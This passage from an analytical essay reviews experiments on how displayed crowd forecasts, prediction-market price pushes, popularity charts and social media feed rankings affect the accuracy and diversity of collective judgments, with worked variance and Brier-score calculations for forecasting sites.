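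Two studies come closer to real forecasting. Five of the 50 topics in Simoiu and colleagues' study involved future events, such as the Academy Awards and American college basketball results, but they did not report the effect of the displays separately for those topics. Becker's dissertation includes a second experiment, on financial forecasts, which focuses on whether individuals improve. In both studies, people answered within a single short session, whereas a question on a forecasting site may stay open for a year, with the crowd's estimate shown every day.

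## Field experiments on rating, forecasting and betting sites

Users of Estimize, a website that opened in 2011, forecast the quarterly earnings per share that companies will report. About a third of them are financial professionals, and many of the rest are students or work in technology. Users earn points for beating the average forecast of Wall Street analysts and lose points for doing worse. Unlike most laboratory participants, they can spend days researching an answer.

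### Hiding the crowd's forecast

Until late 2015, Estimize users could open a page for each company that showed its past earnings, the average Wall Street and Estimize forecasts, and every user's forecast. Da and Huang (2019), in *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds*, used the site's logs to identify which of 38,115 forecasts on 2,147 earnings announcements came from users who had opened this page first. Those forecasts were about 0.7 cents closer to the actual earnings than the others. But for 59% of the announcements, the average forecast of users who had not opened the page was more accurate than the average of those who had.

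Users chose whether to look at others' forecasts, and perhaps those with little information of their own looked more often. To rule this out, Da and Huang ran an experiment with Estimize in 2015. For randomly chosen companies, some randomly chosen users saw a "blind" page that left out the consensus and other users' forecasts but kept the Wall Street average. They paired each blind forecast with the one made closest in time, and at most 24 hours apart, by someone who could see everything. They kept the 103 announcements with at least 15 such pairs. The two groups had similar professions, experience and past accuracy.

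People who could see the other forecasts were individually more accurate by a little over 0.2 cents, and the standard deviation of their forecasts was 11% lower. But the average of the blind forecasts was more accurate for 62 of the 103 announcements. By the diversity prediction theorem, a crowd's average gets worse when the crowd loses more diversity than its members gain in accuracy. Da and Huang report a probability below 0.0001 that the two averages were equally good. That looks too strong, because a fair coin tossed 103 times gives 62 or more heads about 2% of the time. The result is still fairly good evidence that seeing other forecasts made the consensus worse.

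The experiment isolates social information. Only the contents of a company's page changed, and the company's place on the site stayed the same.

### What is best for each user and what is best for the average

A user who wants a good score should usually look at the crowd's forecast, and the average gets worse if everyone does. Suppose 20 users each have a private estimate with error variance 1. The page shows an average with error variance 0.25, which is as good as four private estimates, and all these errors are independent. If each user puts weight k on their own estimate and 1 − k on the displayed average, the expected squared errors are

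individual forecast: k² + 0.25(1 − k)²

average of the 20 forecasts: k²/20 + 0.25(1 − k)².

| Weight on own estimate | Error of each forecast | Error of the average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (blind) | 1.00 | 0.050 |
| 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.042 |
| 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.075 |
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.162 |

Each user's forecast is most accurate with a weight of 0.2 on their own estimate, which cuts their error to a fifth of what it would be without the display. But at that weight, the error of the average is more than three times what it would be without the display, because all 20 forecasts share the display's error and averaging doesn't cancel it. The average is most accurate at a weight of 0.83 rather than 1, because the display adds a little evidence that the 20 users don't have.

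The effect on Estimize was much smaller than in this example, partly because blind users still saw the Wall Street average. Estimize users also relied heavily on their own evidence. Using the earlier data, Da and Huang compared the weight users gave that evidence with the weight that would have made their own forecasts most accurate. They estimated that users who had not opened the page gave their own evidence about 1.7 times the ideal weight, while those who had opened the page gave it about 1.2 times. They suggest that this overconfidence may help explain why the Estimize consensus often beats Wall Street's. The points system encourages overconfidence, since a bold forecast that turns out right earns far more points than a cautious one.

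Blind users in the experiment could also see the full page and revise their forecasts right after making them. In a pilot with 13 companies, they moved on average about 53% of the way toward the displayed consensus, compared with 37% in the laboratory network experiment. The average of the blind forecasts was more accurate than the average of the revised ones for ten companies, less accurate for two, and equally accurate for one.

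The published errors for each company make this result look less impressive. The blind consensus was more accurate for ten companies, by a combined 3.2 cents, and less accurate for two, also by a combined 3.2 cents, nearly all of it from the drug maker Gilead. In this small sample, both averages therefore had the same mean error of 22.9 cents.

In November 2015 Estimize began hiding other users' forecasts from each user until they had entered their own. Over the following year its consensus beat the Wall Street consensus 64% of the time, up from 57% for the same companies before the experiment. This comparison was not randomized, and Wall Street's forecasts may have changed too. When more than 30 forecasts went into the Estimize consensus, the rate rose only from 62% to 67%, which could be chance.

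### The people others look at

A curator that displays individual forecasts has to choose whose to show, and one obvious choice is the most popular forecasters. Da and Huang measured popularity on Estimize with PageRank, the method Google developed for ranking web pages. Users scored highly if many people viewed their forecasts, especially if those people's own forecasts were widely viewed. Popular users forecast more often than others, but popularity was unrelated to average accuracy.

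When many influential users had already forecast, people who opened the page put still less weight on their own evidence. Early forecasts by influential users also predicted which way the consensus would move later. The consensus tended to become less accurate when influential users seemed too optimistic, meaning that they forecast above the consensus on a day when the company's share price did worse than expected. This evidence is observational, but it fits the laboratory results on star networks, where the group's accuracy depended on the person in the middle.

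### Pushing prices on Manifold

Traders in a prediction market can profit by correcting a wrong price, so they might be expected to reverse a price change that isn't based on information. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, tested this on 817 Manifold markets between December 2023 and April 2024. They randomly assigned each market to one of three groups. They bought enough "yes" shares to raise the price by 5 percentage points in the first group, bought enough "no" shares to lower it by 5 points in the second, and left the third alone. They then recorded prices every hour for 30 days, and once more after 60 days.

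| Time since the trade | Gap between "yes" and "no" groups, in points | Share of the gap that traders had closed |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 10 | 0 |
| 1 week | 7.5 | 25% |
| 30 days | 6.9 | 31% |
| 60 days | 5.6 | 44% |

Traders corrected the price quickly at first, then slowly, and more than half of the original change remained two months later. In an earlier racetrack experiment that Rasooly and Rozzi discuss, the effect of random bets disappeared within about 20 minutes. But the experimenter cancelled those bets after about 12 minutes, and racegoers probably agree more about a horse's chances than traders do about a war.

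A well-functioning market could leave part of the push in place for two reasons. One is that traders have limited money and dislike risk. Rasooly and Rozzi simulated a market with 11 traders who had fixed beliefs spread evenly from 0% to 100%, and pushed the price from 50 to 55 cents. The traders reversed only about 40% of the push. The other reason is that traders can't see whether the last buyer knew something, so they reasonably take a higher price as a sign that the event is more likely. When the simulated traders took the price entirely at face value, they did not correct it at all.

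Some kinds of market recovered faster than others. These are the gaps that remained after one week:

| Feature of the market | Gap with the feature | Gap without it | Probability of so large a difference by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trading in the previous 24 hours | 4.9 | 8.1 | 4% |
| Same question on Metaculus | 5.3 | 7.7 | 10% |
| Many traders | 6.7 | 8.3 | 6% |
| Many comments | 6.9 | 8.4 | 7% |
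| High total trading volume | 6.9 | 8.1 | 19% |

"Many" and "high" here mean at or above the median. All five differences go in the direction that the simulations or the researchers' reasoning predicted, but only the first passes the usual 5% test. Rasooly and Rozzi could not assign these features at random, so busy markets may differ from quiet ones in other ways. The Metaculus result makes sense if an outside estimate gives traders grounds to distrust a price that has moved for no reason. Even in the quarter of markets with the most traders, only 37% of the push had disappeared after a week.

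A 5-point push does little harm to accuracy. If the original price was the right probability, the push adds 0.05² = 0.0025 to the expected Brier score. After 60 days, when the average market was about 2.8 points off, the increase was about 0.0008. Metaculus's past Brier scores of 0.107 to 0.126 are over a hundred times that increase. A 20-point push would add 0.04 at first, but Rasooly and Rozzi suspect, without having tested it, that traders would find such a large move implausible and correct more of it.

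The researchers repeated the experiment with money when Manifold briefly ran markets in a currency that users could exchange for about a dollar per unit. In 110 of these markets, they moved prices by 4 points at an average cost of $15.72 per market. Traders again closed part of the gap, perhaps a little faster than before, but prices in the "yes" group were still higher on each of the six days with full data. Manifold then shut the money markets down.

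The trades might also have moved a question up some users' lists, because Manifold's 2022 feed recorded when each question last drew a bet. That would affect "yes" and "no" purchases equally, so the gap between the two groups must come from the price itself. Extra visibility may still have brought in traders who sped up the correction.

If recent trading does speed up correction, errors on quiet questions will last longer when a curator keeps sending people to the busiest ones. Someone who wanted to mislead the site's readers could then do it most cheaply on questions the curator rarely shows.

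### Parallel charts of the same songs

The researchers changed what Estimize and Manifold users saw after those users had found the question, so an experiment on a music website gives better evidence on how popularity affects which items people open. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, recruited 14,341 people, mostly from a website for teenagers, and offered them 48 songs by unknown bands. Visitors could listen to any song, rate it and download it.

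In each of two experiments, a fifth of the visitors saw no information about other people's choices. The researchers divided the rest among eight "worlds" of about 700 people each, where visitors saw how many times earlier visitors to their world had downloaded each song. Every world began with the same songs and no downloads, so any differences between them came from chance and from visitors influencing one another.

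In the first experiment, the songs appeared in a grid, in a random order for each visitor, so the download counts were the only sign of popularity. In the second, they appeared in one column, with the most downloaded song at the top in the eight worlds. The first experiment therefore measures the effect of social information alone, and the second measures the combined effect of social information and position. *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market* (Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues, 2012) lists the results and measures inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every song gets the same number of downloads and close to 1 if one song gets them all.

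| What visitors saw | Inequality of downloads | Average difference in a song's market share between two groups |
|---|---|---|
| Grid, no counts | 0.25 | 0.5 points |
| Grid with counts, random order | 0.35 | 0.8 points |
| Column, no counts, random order | 0.20 | 0.4 points |
| Column with counts, most popular first | 0.51 | 1.3 points |

Since the average song has a market share of 2.1%, a difference of 1.3 points between two worlds is large. The songs that did best without social information rarely did badly in any world, and the worst rarely did well, but most of the others could have almost any result. Showing the counts raised inequality by 0.10, and also sorting by them raised it by 0.31 in total. The difference between these figures is only a rough measure of the effect of position, because the layout also changed and so did the visitors, with women making up 36% of the first group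 and 74% of the second.

Krumme and colleagues found that people first chose a song to listen to and then decided separately whether to download it. The first choice depended on the song's title, its position and how many times others had downloaded it. Even when no download counts were shown, people were more likely to try songs near the top of the column. The counts had no direct effect on whether people downloaded a song after listening to it.

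Opening a forecast question is like choosing a song to try, so these results suggest how a popularity ranking would spread forecasters across questions. The median visitor listened to only one song, so the top of the list had a great deal of influence. Suppose a site has 48 questions and 960 forecasts, with a correlation of 0.1 between errors. If 12 questions get 35 forecasts each and 36 get 15, which is about as unequal as the column in random order, the variance of the crowd's mean forecast averages 0.151s² across questions, where s² is the variance of a single forecast's error. If 12 get 59 and 36 get 7, which is about as unequal as the sorted column, the average rises to 0.200s². By this rough calculation, sorting by popularity raises the average variance by a third, even though individual forecasts are no less accurate.

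On Estimize, the displayed figures did change people's answers, so entering a forecast differs from downloading a song. A song also has no right answer, so Salganik and colleagues had to measure its quality by its popularity among people without social information. Early luck can draw a crowd to either a song or a forecast question, but only the question has an outcome that later shows whether the crowd was right.

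More visitors would not have removed the luck. When Krumme and colleagues simulated the second experiment with 100,000 listens instead of about 2,500, people downloaded 51 songs per 100 listens instead of 39, so the ranking was gradually leading them to better songs. But a song's market share still differed by 0.8 percentage points between worlds that sorted songs by download count, while the difference between groups without social information fell almost to zero.

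### False popularity and random votes

In *Leading the Herd Astray*, Salganik and Watts (2008) tested false popularity information on a similar music site. They showed 12,207 visitors a reversed popularity ranking, with the least popular songs at the top. Most songs then moved toward their false position, but the market as a whole did not follow the false ranking, partly because the very best songs recovered over time.

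Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) gave randomly chosen comments on a social news website a false first vote, either up or down. Later users mostly corrected the false downvotes but added to the false upvotes, and the upvoted comments ended with higher scores. On a site that sorts comments by score, a false upvote would also move a comment higher on the page, which would add to the effect.

On Manifold, by contrast, Rasooly and Rozzi found no clear difference between the effects of false "yes" and false "no" trades. This is probably because a trader can profit by correcting a price in either direction, whereas a reader who thinks a comment's score is too high gains nothing by voting it down.

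### When ratings correct themselves

Sites that ask for a star rating and display the running average are closer to forecasting polls than sites that count votes. *Social Influence Distorts Ratings in Online Interfaces* (Kontalexi, Gelastopoulos and Analytis, 2025) notes that researchers have studied rating sites comparatively little, and that much of the existing work predicts that ratings correct themselves once enough people have rated. The paper presents a mathematical model, which can show when this prediction should hold but not how often it does.

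As in the earlier calculation for people who answer in sequence, each person moves a fraction λ of the way from a private rating r toward the average so far, but here λ can differ from person to person.

If λ has nothing to do with r, the average ends up at the true mean of the private ratings, however strong the influence is. Early mistakes and short-lived attacks wash out. If λ and r are related, the average settles instead at

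average of (1 − λ)r / average of (1 − λ),

so people who resist influence count for more. Suppose half of the users would privately say 90% and move 20% of the way toward the display, and the other half would say 50% and move 80% of the way. The private mean is 70%, but the displayed average settles at 82%.

For hotel ratings, 82% would be a distortion, because the aim is to find out what guests privately think, but for a forecast it may be an improvement. The crowd moves toward the truth if the people at 90% resist because they know more, and away from it if they are only stubborn. In the laboratory's even networks, accurate people revised less, and the crowd moved toward the truth. Only the outcomes of many questions can show which case is more common.

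Early users can have a permanent effect if people are influenced more when the average is far from their own view. Suppose half of the users would privately say 10% and half 90%, and they move 90% of the way toward the average if it is more than 40 points from their view and 20% of the way otherwise. The average then settles at about 19% or 81%, depending on who came first. Kontalexi and colleagues proved that this can't happen if people are influenced less by a distant average. (A note on their simulations attributes the two end points to this second pattern, but their proof rules that out.)

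It is unknown which pattern is typical of forecasters. Someone who sees a figure far from their own may suspect that they have missed some news, or that the crowd has. Neither the model nor these rating sites includes a reward for accuracy. A Brier score would give people a reason to find out who missed the news.

### Paying people to come back

Engagement features may lead to fresher forecasts by bringing people back to a site more often. People who update more often tend to forecast better, partly because their forecasts include newer information. But forecasters learn their scores only after the event, which may be months away. In *The Effectiveness of Peer Prediction in Long-Term Forecasting*, Mandal, Radanović and Parkes (2020) tested whether daily feedback based on comparison with other forecasters could substitute for those scores in the meantime.

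They recruited 891 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and asked them the same 18 questions about sport, entertainment, politics and the economy. One was whether the price of bitcoin would rise above $6,500 on a certain day. People could return and update for seven days in October 2018. The researchers assigned them at random to one of four arrangements, which differed in what they paid for:

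- accuracy, with the payment at the end;
- agreement with other people, with a payment every day;
- accuracy at the end, with a daily message that told people which quarter of the group they were in for agreement;
- both accuracy at the end and agreement every day.

The method for rewarding agreement is called peer prediction. It pays people for how well their forecast on a question fits other people's forecasts on that question, minus a similar score for how well their answers fit other people's answers to different questions. Entering 90% for everything therefore earns nothing extra. Participants saw only their payment or rank, not other people's forecasts, so the social information was indirect.

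Daily payments increased engagement. People who received them updated more often, came back on more days and changed their forecasts by more than people paid only for accuracy at the end. The table gives accuracy as Brier scores.

| Arrangement | Average person | Simple mean of all forecasts | Weighted aggregate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 0.275 | 0.196 | 0.128 |
| Daily pay for agreement | 0.280 | 0.201 | 0.166 |
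| Accuracy, with daily rank | 0.274 | 0.195 | 0.109 |
| Accuracy, with daily pay for agreement | 0.283 | 0.210 | 0.149 |

The weighted aggregate uses only the 75 people in each group who updated most, gives more weight to those with more updates and pushes the result toward 0% or 100%. Across all questions, Mandal and colleagues found no significant differences in the accuracy of these aggregates. With some ways of averaging, the two groups with daily payments were significantly less accurate on both easy questions and questions for which news kept arriving. The researchers think daily payments hurt accuracy on the easy questions by encouraging people to change forecasts that needed little changing. Paying for agreement may also discourage people from reporting something that only they know.

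The evidence for daily rank is weak, although it looks better and Mandal and colleagues recommend it. People who received a rank came back on fewer days than people who were paid only for accuracy. They updated more only when the comparison was limited to the 75 most active people in each group. That comparison isn't fully fair, since the feedback may have affected who became most active. With only 18 questions, one or two surprising outcomes could also change the order of the groups.

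The average participant also scored worse than 0.25, the score for answering 50% to every question, so experienced users of a forecasting site might respond differently. All participants saw the same 18 questions, so the extra engagement went into updating old forecasts. A curator that attracts extra visits by showing people new and exciting questions would not necessarily lead them to update their old forecasts.

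Da and Huang found that Estimize users were more likely to enter a forecast when the page hid other users' forecasts than when it showed them, so hiding the crowd's forecast need not reduce engagement.

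## Field experiments on ranked social media feeds

Social media rankings determine what people find in the first place, unlike the changes to pages on Estimize and Manifold. Researchers have tested such rankings on thousands of users.

Field experiments on ranked feeds measure exposure, attitudes or accuracy. Exposure is what appears on people's screens, such as the share of angry posts. Attitudes are what people feel or favor, such as how warmly they regard the other party. Accuracy is whether their beliefs are true. A ranking can change exposure without changing attitudes, and many attitudes, such as how much priority someone gives to immigration, are neither right nor wrong. A forecasting site needs to know how accurate people's combined beliefs are, which researchers have measured least.

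Each post in a feed also combines a topic that the ranking selected with another person's opinion, usually with a count of likes attached. When users' views change, these experiments usually can't show whether the topic or the opinion changed them. A forecasting site can separate the two effects.

### What an engagement ranking shows people

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) compared two feeds for each of 806 Twitter users in February 2023. One was the first ten tweets Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown the user, and the other was the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed. Each user rated the tweets from both feeds in random order, so the comparison accounts for users' choices of whom to follow.

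The ranked tweets expressed 0.47 standard deviations more anger than those in the chronological feed. They were also 0.24 standard deviations more partisan and 0.24 more hostile to the other party. If the ratings followed bell curves, a random tweet from the ranked feed would be angrier than a random one from the chronological feed about 63% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. Reading the ranked tweets made users feel worse about the other party by 0.17 standard deviations.

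Milli and colleagues also asked users whether they wanted to see more tweets like each one. Compared with the chronological tweets, users liked the ranked tweets 0.06 standard deviations more overall, but liked the ranked political tweets 0.18 standard deviations less. The researchers then built a third feed for each user from the ten tweets the user most wanted to see. It contained less anger and hostility, but mainly because it had fewer tweets from the opposing political side. Attacks on the user's opponents were about as common as before. A forecasting site that asked its users what they wanted to read might therefore get calmer discussions in which people saw less of the opposing case. However, the third feed could draw on only about 20 tweets per user, and Twitter's ranking had picked about half of them.

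Later in 2023, after Twitter became X, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues collected the first 100 posts in the algorithmic and chronological feeds of several hundred users (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). Posts from news organizations were 58% less common in the algorithmic feed, while posts from political activists were 27% more common and those from entertainment accounts 21% more common. The median post had 933 likes in the algorithmic feed and 40 in the chronological feed.

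Forecasters who relied on such a feed would see fewer news reports and more commentary. They would probably also read more of the same posts, since a post with 933 likes has usually reached more people than one with 40. In the variance formula, less evidence raises s² and shared reading raises r, so both would make the aggregate less accurate. This is an inference from what participants in these studies saw, because none of them made a forecast.

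Engagement ranking may also affect some people's information more than others'. In *Personalized Rankings and User Engagement*, Moehring (2023) studied Reddit's largest politics community, where users comment on news articles. Reddit's ranking code was public, so Moehring could recalculate each post's score and compare posts with almost equal scores, whose order is close to chance. Moving from second place to first raised the number of comments a post received by 43.6%.

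Moehring used this result to model which articles each user would comment on under other rankings. When the simulated ranking maximized each user's comments, people who usually commented on articles from credible publishers continued to do so, while those who usually commented on articles from less credible publishers saw and commented on even more of them. A forecasting poll that weighted everyone equally would then include a growing group of badly informed people, although a poll that weighted people by their past scores could give them less influence. The credibility ratings describe publishers, so the model can't show whether readers believed anything false, and some may have commented on an article to object to it.

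### Switching the algorithm off, and on

During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta replaced the ranked feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. Guess and colleagues published the results in 2023. According to Gauthier and colleagues' summary, these users saw substantially different political content and used the platforms less, but their polarization and political attitudes did not change detectably.

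The Meta experiment tested only the effect of switching the algorithm off. In 2023, X let users choose between the algorithmic and chronological feeds, so Gauthier and colleagues could test switching it both on and off. They randomly assigned each participant to one of the feeds and paid them to keep it for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people who completed the final survey, about three quarters had used the algorithmic feed before the experiment. The table compares people who had to switch with similar people who kept the feed they had. Effects are in standard deviations, and a positive effect on a political view means a more conservative or pro-Kremlin view.

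| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Use of X | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump is unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 |
| Partisanship and hostility between parties | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Share of conservative accounts among those followed | +0.17 | +0.01 |

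The effects of switching the ranked feed on are all statistically significant except the one on partisanship, and none of the effects of switching it off are significant. Among people who had used the chronological feed, 25% of those who switched to the ranked feed thought the investigations of Trump were unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed.

Switching the ranked feed on moved people 0.12 standard deviations toward conservative positions on an index of all the political views. Switching it off moved them 0.02 in the same direction, with a margin of error of about 0.04, which rules out a reversal similar in size to the effect of switching on. A small sample doesn't explain why switching off had no effect, because 3,759 people were in that part of the experiment and only 1,206 were in the other.

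Gauthier and colleagues think the explanation lies in whom people follow. The algorithm showed users conservative activists, and some users began to follow them. By the end, the chronological feeds of people who had switched to the algorithm contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of those who had not. People who had switched would therefore keep seeing such posts if they switched back.

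The researchers did not switch the algorithm on and then off for the same people, so they had to infer that the effect lasts. Chitiva and Hernández go beyond this evidence when they describe the shift in opinion as persisting after the algorithm is switched off. People who choose a chronological feed may also react differently to new content. Gauthier and colleagues got similar results after adjusting for age, education and other recorded traits, but they could not adjust for unrecorded traits.

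Despite these doubts, the two experiments had consistent results on switching the algorithm off. Most of the Facebook and Instagram users had presumably chosen whom to follow while the algorithm was running, so their chronological feeds still reflected its earlier suggestions. The X result may also depend on the platform and the year. X's algorithm favored conservative posts, and views changed mostly among Republicans and independents.

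Experiments that assign feeds to individual users miss another effect of ranking, as Milli and colleagues point out about the Meta experiment. If people learn to write posts that the algorithm ranks highly, those posts also appear in the chronological feeds used for comparison.

The operator of a forecasting site that has ranked by engagement for years could make the same mistake when testing the ranking's effects. Its users will have chosen which topics and forecasters to follow from what the curator showed them. If the operator turned the ranking off for a month and accuracy stayed the same, the ranking could still have done harm. A better test would give new users different rankings from their first day.

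### Reordering hostile posts

Replacing a ranked feed with a chronological one changes many things at once, but Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, changed only how many hostile political posts people saw. A language model checked each political post on X for eight attitudes, including animosity toward the other party and support for political violence, and flagged those that expressed at least four. In the summer of 2024, a browser extension moved flagged posts far down some users' feeds and added more of them to others' feeds. The change lasted a week, and 1,256 people completed the experiment.

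People who saw fewer hostile posts rated the other party 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group did on a scale from 0 to 100, and people who saw more rated it 2.5 degrees colder than theirs did. Anger, measured by questions placed in the feed, also changed by about 5 points out of 100 in each direction, but this effect had disappeared by the survey after the experiment. The extension moved down about 85 posts per person per day for the first group and added only about 11 for the second. The nearly equal effects on warmth may be a coincidence, because either could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to more than 4 degrees.

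*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five new rankings on Facebook, X and Reddit at the same time. The 9,386 participants used the sites on desktop computers between September 2024 and February 2025. Each person got either one of the new rankings or the platforms' own. The table gives effects on polarization and news knowledge in standard deviations.

| Ranking | Polarization | News knowledge | Minutes per day on X |
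|---|---|---|---|
| Moves constructive posts up | −0.015 | +0.041 | +0.15 |
| Moves constructive posts up and toxic ones down | −0.042* | −0.028 | +0.48* |
| Replaces political posts with ones that defy party stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.019 | +0.36* |
| Replaces political posts with ones that both parties should like | −0.011 | −0.019 | −0.51* |
| Adds posts from 95 reliable news outlets | −0.044* | −0.089 | +0.19 |

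Across all five rankings, polarization fell by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between how warmly people rated their own party and the other one narrowed by 1.5 degrees, a result that on its own just misses statistical significance at the 5% level. Stray and colleagues equate this narrowing to reversing about two and a half years of rising polarization in the United States, but it is small compared with the average gap of 40 degrees.

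These effects are consistent with the Meta results if hostile posts are common in both ranked and chronological feeds. Stray and colleagues list other Facebook and Instagram experiments that reduced reshared posts, posts from like-minded sources or political advertising. Those experiments also found no effect on attitudes, but none selected posts by hostility.

### What other rankings cost in engagement

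A company will be more willing to rank for something other than engagement if it loses little engagement by doing so. In Piccardi and colleagues' experiment, removing hostile posts had no significant effect on visits, reposts or likes. Stray and colleagues report that their rankings reduced daily use by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.20 minutes on Reddit, and raised it by 0.32 minutes on X. Participants spent about eight and a half minutes a day on the three sites combined.

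The increase on X is less certain than it looks. The reported averages for all five rankings are almost identical to those for the two that only reorder posts, but the simple average of the five separate estimates for X is 0.13 minutes. Stray and colleagues don't know why X differed from the other sites. In *Another algorithm is possible*, Stafford speculates that X's own ranking had become so infuriating that users found the alternatives a relief.

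In Moehring's model, a Reddit ranking that maximized comments on articles from credible publishers would reduce total comments by 5.0%. A compromise ranking would raise the average user's share of comments on credible publishers by 6.8 percentage points and reduce total comments by only 2.0%. The compromise works like adding a term for accuracy to an engagement score. The estimates assume that users' tastes stay the same, so they leave out users who gradually leave or come to prefer better sources.

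### When a temporary change retrains the ranking

Ranking algorithms learn from what users do, so a short experiment can have lasting effects. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) studied a short-video platform's campaign to get users to go to bed. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform boosted videos in which celebrities urged viewers to sleep, but only for randomly chosen users. During the campaign week, those users' late-night use rose by 14.75% and their overall use by 2.18%. Their use stayed higher for weeks after the boost ended.

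Luo and colleagues argue that the recommender had been showing some users too little celebrity content to detect that they liked it. The campaign produced the missing data, and the recommender then showed those users more of that content. The platform's logs fit this account, since the recommender gave more weight to related videos after the boost ended.

On a forecasting site, an operator could boost neglected questions for a week and let the curator learn who answers them. Unlike a permanent rule, this would reduce engagement only slightly, and some of the benefit might last. But the curator would learn who was interested in the questions, not who forecasts them well. The operator would also need to keep measuring accuracy after the boost ended, because the curator might later direct people to questions the operator didn't expect.

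### Whether beliefs become more accurate

In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Jason Burton wrote that there was no decisive evidence on whether engagement ranking helps or hinders people in forming accurate beliefs. Stray and colleagues' experiment included a news test, one of the few attempts to find out. Each survey showed participants five recent political headlines, some of which the researchers had altered to be false, and asked which events had happened. In one false headline, Kamala Harris promised to ban fracking.

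None of the five rankings changed people's scores significantly, not even the one that added posts from reliable news outlets. The average effect was −0.024 standard deviations, and the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from −0.11 to +0.07. Participants who were not Democrats scored 0.15 standard deviations worse under the new rankings, but Stray and colleagues compared many subgroups, so this may be chance. The scores are also a rough measure of what someone knows, because they are based on only five headlines.

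Testing people individually can also miss a loss of independence between their judgments. If a ranking made 1,000 people read the same posts and get the same headlines wrong, each person might still be right 60% of the time, but the majority would also be right only 60% of the time, instead of almost every time. To detect this, researchers would have to compare the groups' combined answers, which Stray and colleagues do not report.

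A shift in attitudes could also make a crowd less accurate if it carried over into forecasts. Suppose 1,000 people make unbiased forecasts with a typical error of 20 points, and a ranking moves them all in one direction by 0.12 standard deviations, the size of the attitude shift on X. That adds a shared error of 2.4 points. If the correlation between their other errors is 0.01, the typical error of their average rises from 2.1 points to 3.2. If the correlation is 0.1, it rises from 6.4 to 6.8. A shared slant therefore increases error proportionally more in a crowd that was otherwise very accurate. Nobody has tested whether opinions about Trump or Ukraine that people pick up from a feed change their forecasts.

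Burton has since worked on an experiment that measures accuracy directly. Its results suggest that feeds need not divide or mislead people, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized beliefs* ("SoMe" means social media).

### Parallel copies of one feed

None of these experiments shows how much early luck affects which posts a ranking promotes. Researchers have registered an experiment that could measure this on Graze Trending News, a feed for users of the social network Bluesky. Like the music experiment with its separate charts, it runs several copies of the same market side by side.

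The plan divides about 9,000 users at random among nine copies of the feed, three for each of three ranking rules. One rule ranks posts by how many likes, replies and reposts they get. The other two divide those counts by how often the feed has shown the post, so that a post doesn't rise just because more people saw it, and one of them reacts faster to early responses. Each copy records responses separately, and posts leave the feed after 48 hours.

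Lock-in is stronger when results differ more between copies that share a rule. The researchers expect a trade-off, in which rules that spread attention more evenly may also make it harder to predict which posts succeed.

All users see the same public like counts, whichever copy they are in, so differences between copies with the same rule must come from what the ranking shows people and how they respond to it. The shared counts may also make the copies more alike, so the experiment could underestimate lock-in on a site where each copy showed its own counts.

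The June 22, 2026 version of the plan scheduled the test for June 23 to September 23 and the end of the trial for March 2027. It listed the trial as still in development and contained no results. It defined a post's quality by how often people respond to it in a chronological feed, so the results will show whether a ranking finds posts that people like, but not whether those posts are true.

A forecasting site could use the same design and check the results against outcomes. Suppose three copies of the site open the same question, and their aggregate forecasts end up at 40%, 55% and 70%. The variance between them, 0.0225, is an estimate of how much luck adds to each copy's expected Brier score. That would be about a fifth of Metaculus's past Brier score. An estimate from one question is very rough, but a few hundred questions would show how much accuracy the site was losing to chance differences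 in ranking. Its operator could start measuring this before any of the questions had resolved.

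## What happens when questions are chosen for interest

A curator can make forecasts less accurate even on a site where people don't see each other's forecasts. Its choice of questions affects how many people answer each one, who they are, and what kinds of events go into the site's record.

### Thin crowds

Suppose 1,000 people each make one private forecast on a site with ten equally important questions, and their errors are independent with variance s². If 100 people answer each question, the variance of every mean is s²/100, or 0.01s². If the site promotes one question so heavily that 910 people answer it and only 10 answer each of the others, the average variance is

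(1/910 + 9 × 1/10)s² / 10 = 0.090s²,

about nine times as large. If a typical person is off by 20 points, the mean on the promoted question is now off by 0.7 points instead of 2, and the mean on each of the other nine is off by 6.3.

The factor of nine depends on independence. If errors have a correlation r of 0.1, the allocation matters less:

| Forecasts per question | Average variance, r = 0 | Average variance, r = 0.1 | Added Brier score, r = 0.1 and s² = 0.04 |
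|---|---|---|---|
| 100 on each of ten | 0.010s² | 0.109s² | 0.004 |
| 910 on one, 10 on each of nine | 0.090s² | 0.181s² | 0.007 |
| 991 on one, 1 on each of nine | 0.900s² | 0.910s² | 0.036 |

When forecasters' errors are correlated, crowds of ten worsen the site's average Brier score by about 0.003, which is small compared with Metaculus's past scores of more than 0.1. The loss is serious when a ranking leaves questions with one forecaster or none.

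An uneven split of forecasters can be right if some questions matter more than others. For questions of equal difficulty, the total error weighted by importance is lowest when the number of forecasters on each question is proportional to the square root of its importance. A question that matters 100 times as much as another should get ten times as many forecasters. A split of 910 to 10 would be right only if the promoted question mattered about 8,300 times as much as each of the others.

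### Where the bets go

Money can be spread very unevenly across the questions on real sites. Mahrous (2026), in *What Prediction-Market Contracts Reveal at Launch*, studied 802,863 resolved Polymarket markets and found that the busiest 1% drew 62.4% of the money. The mean market drew $84,404 and the median $3,542. About 43% of the markets asked whether a cryptocurrency would go up or down within a 15-minute window. The dollar figures don't show how many people forecast on each market, so they can't go straight into the variance formula.

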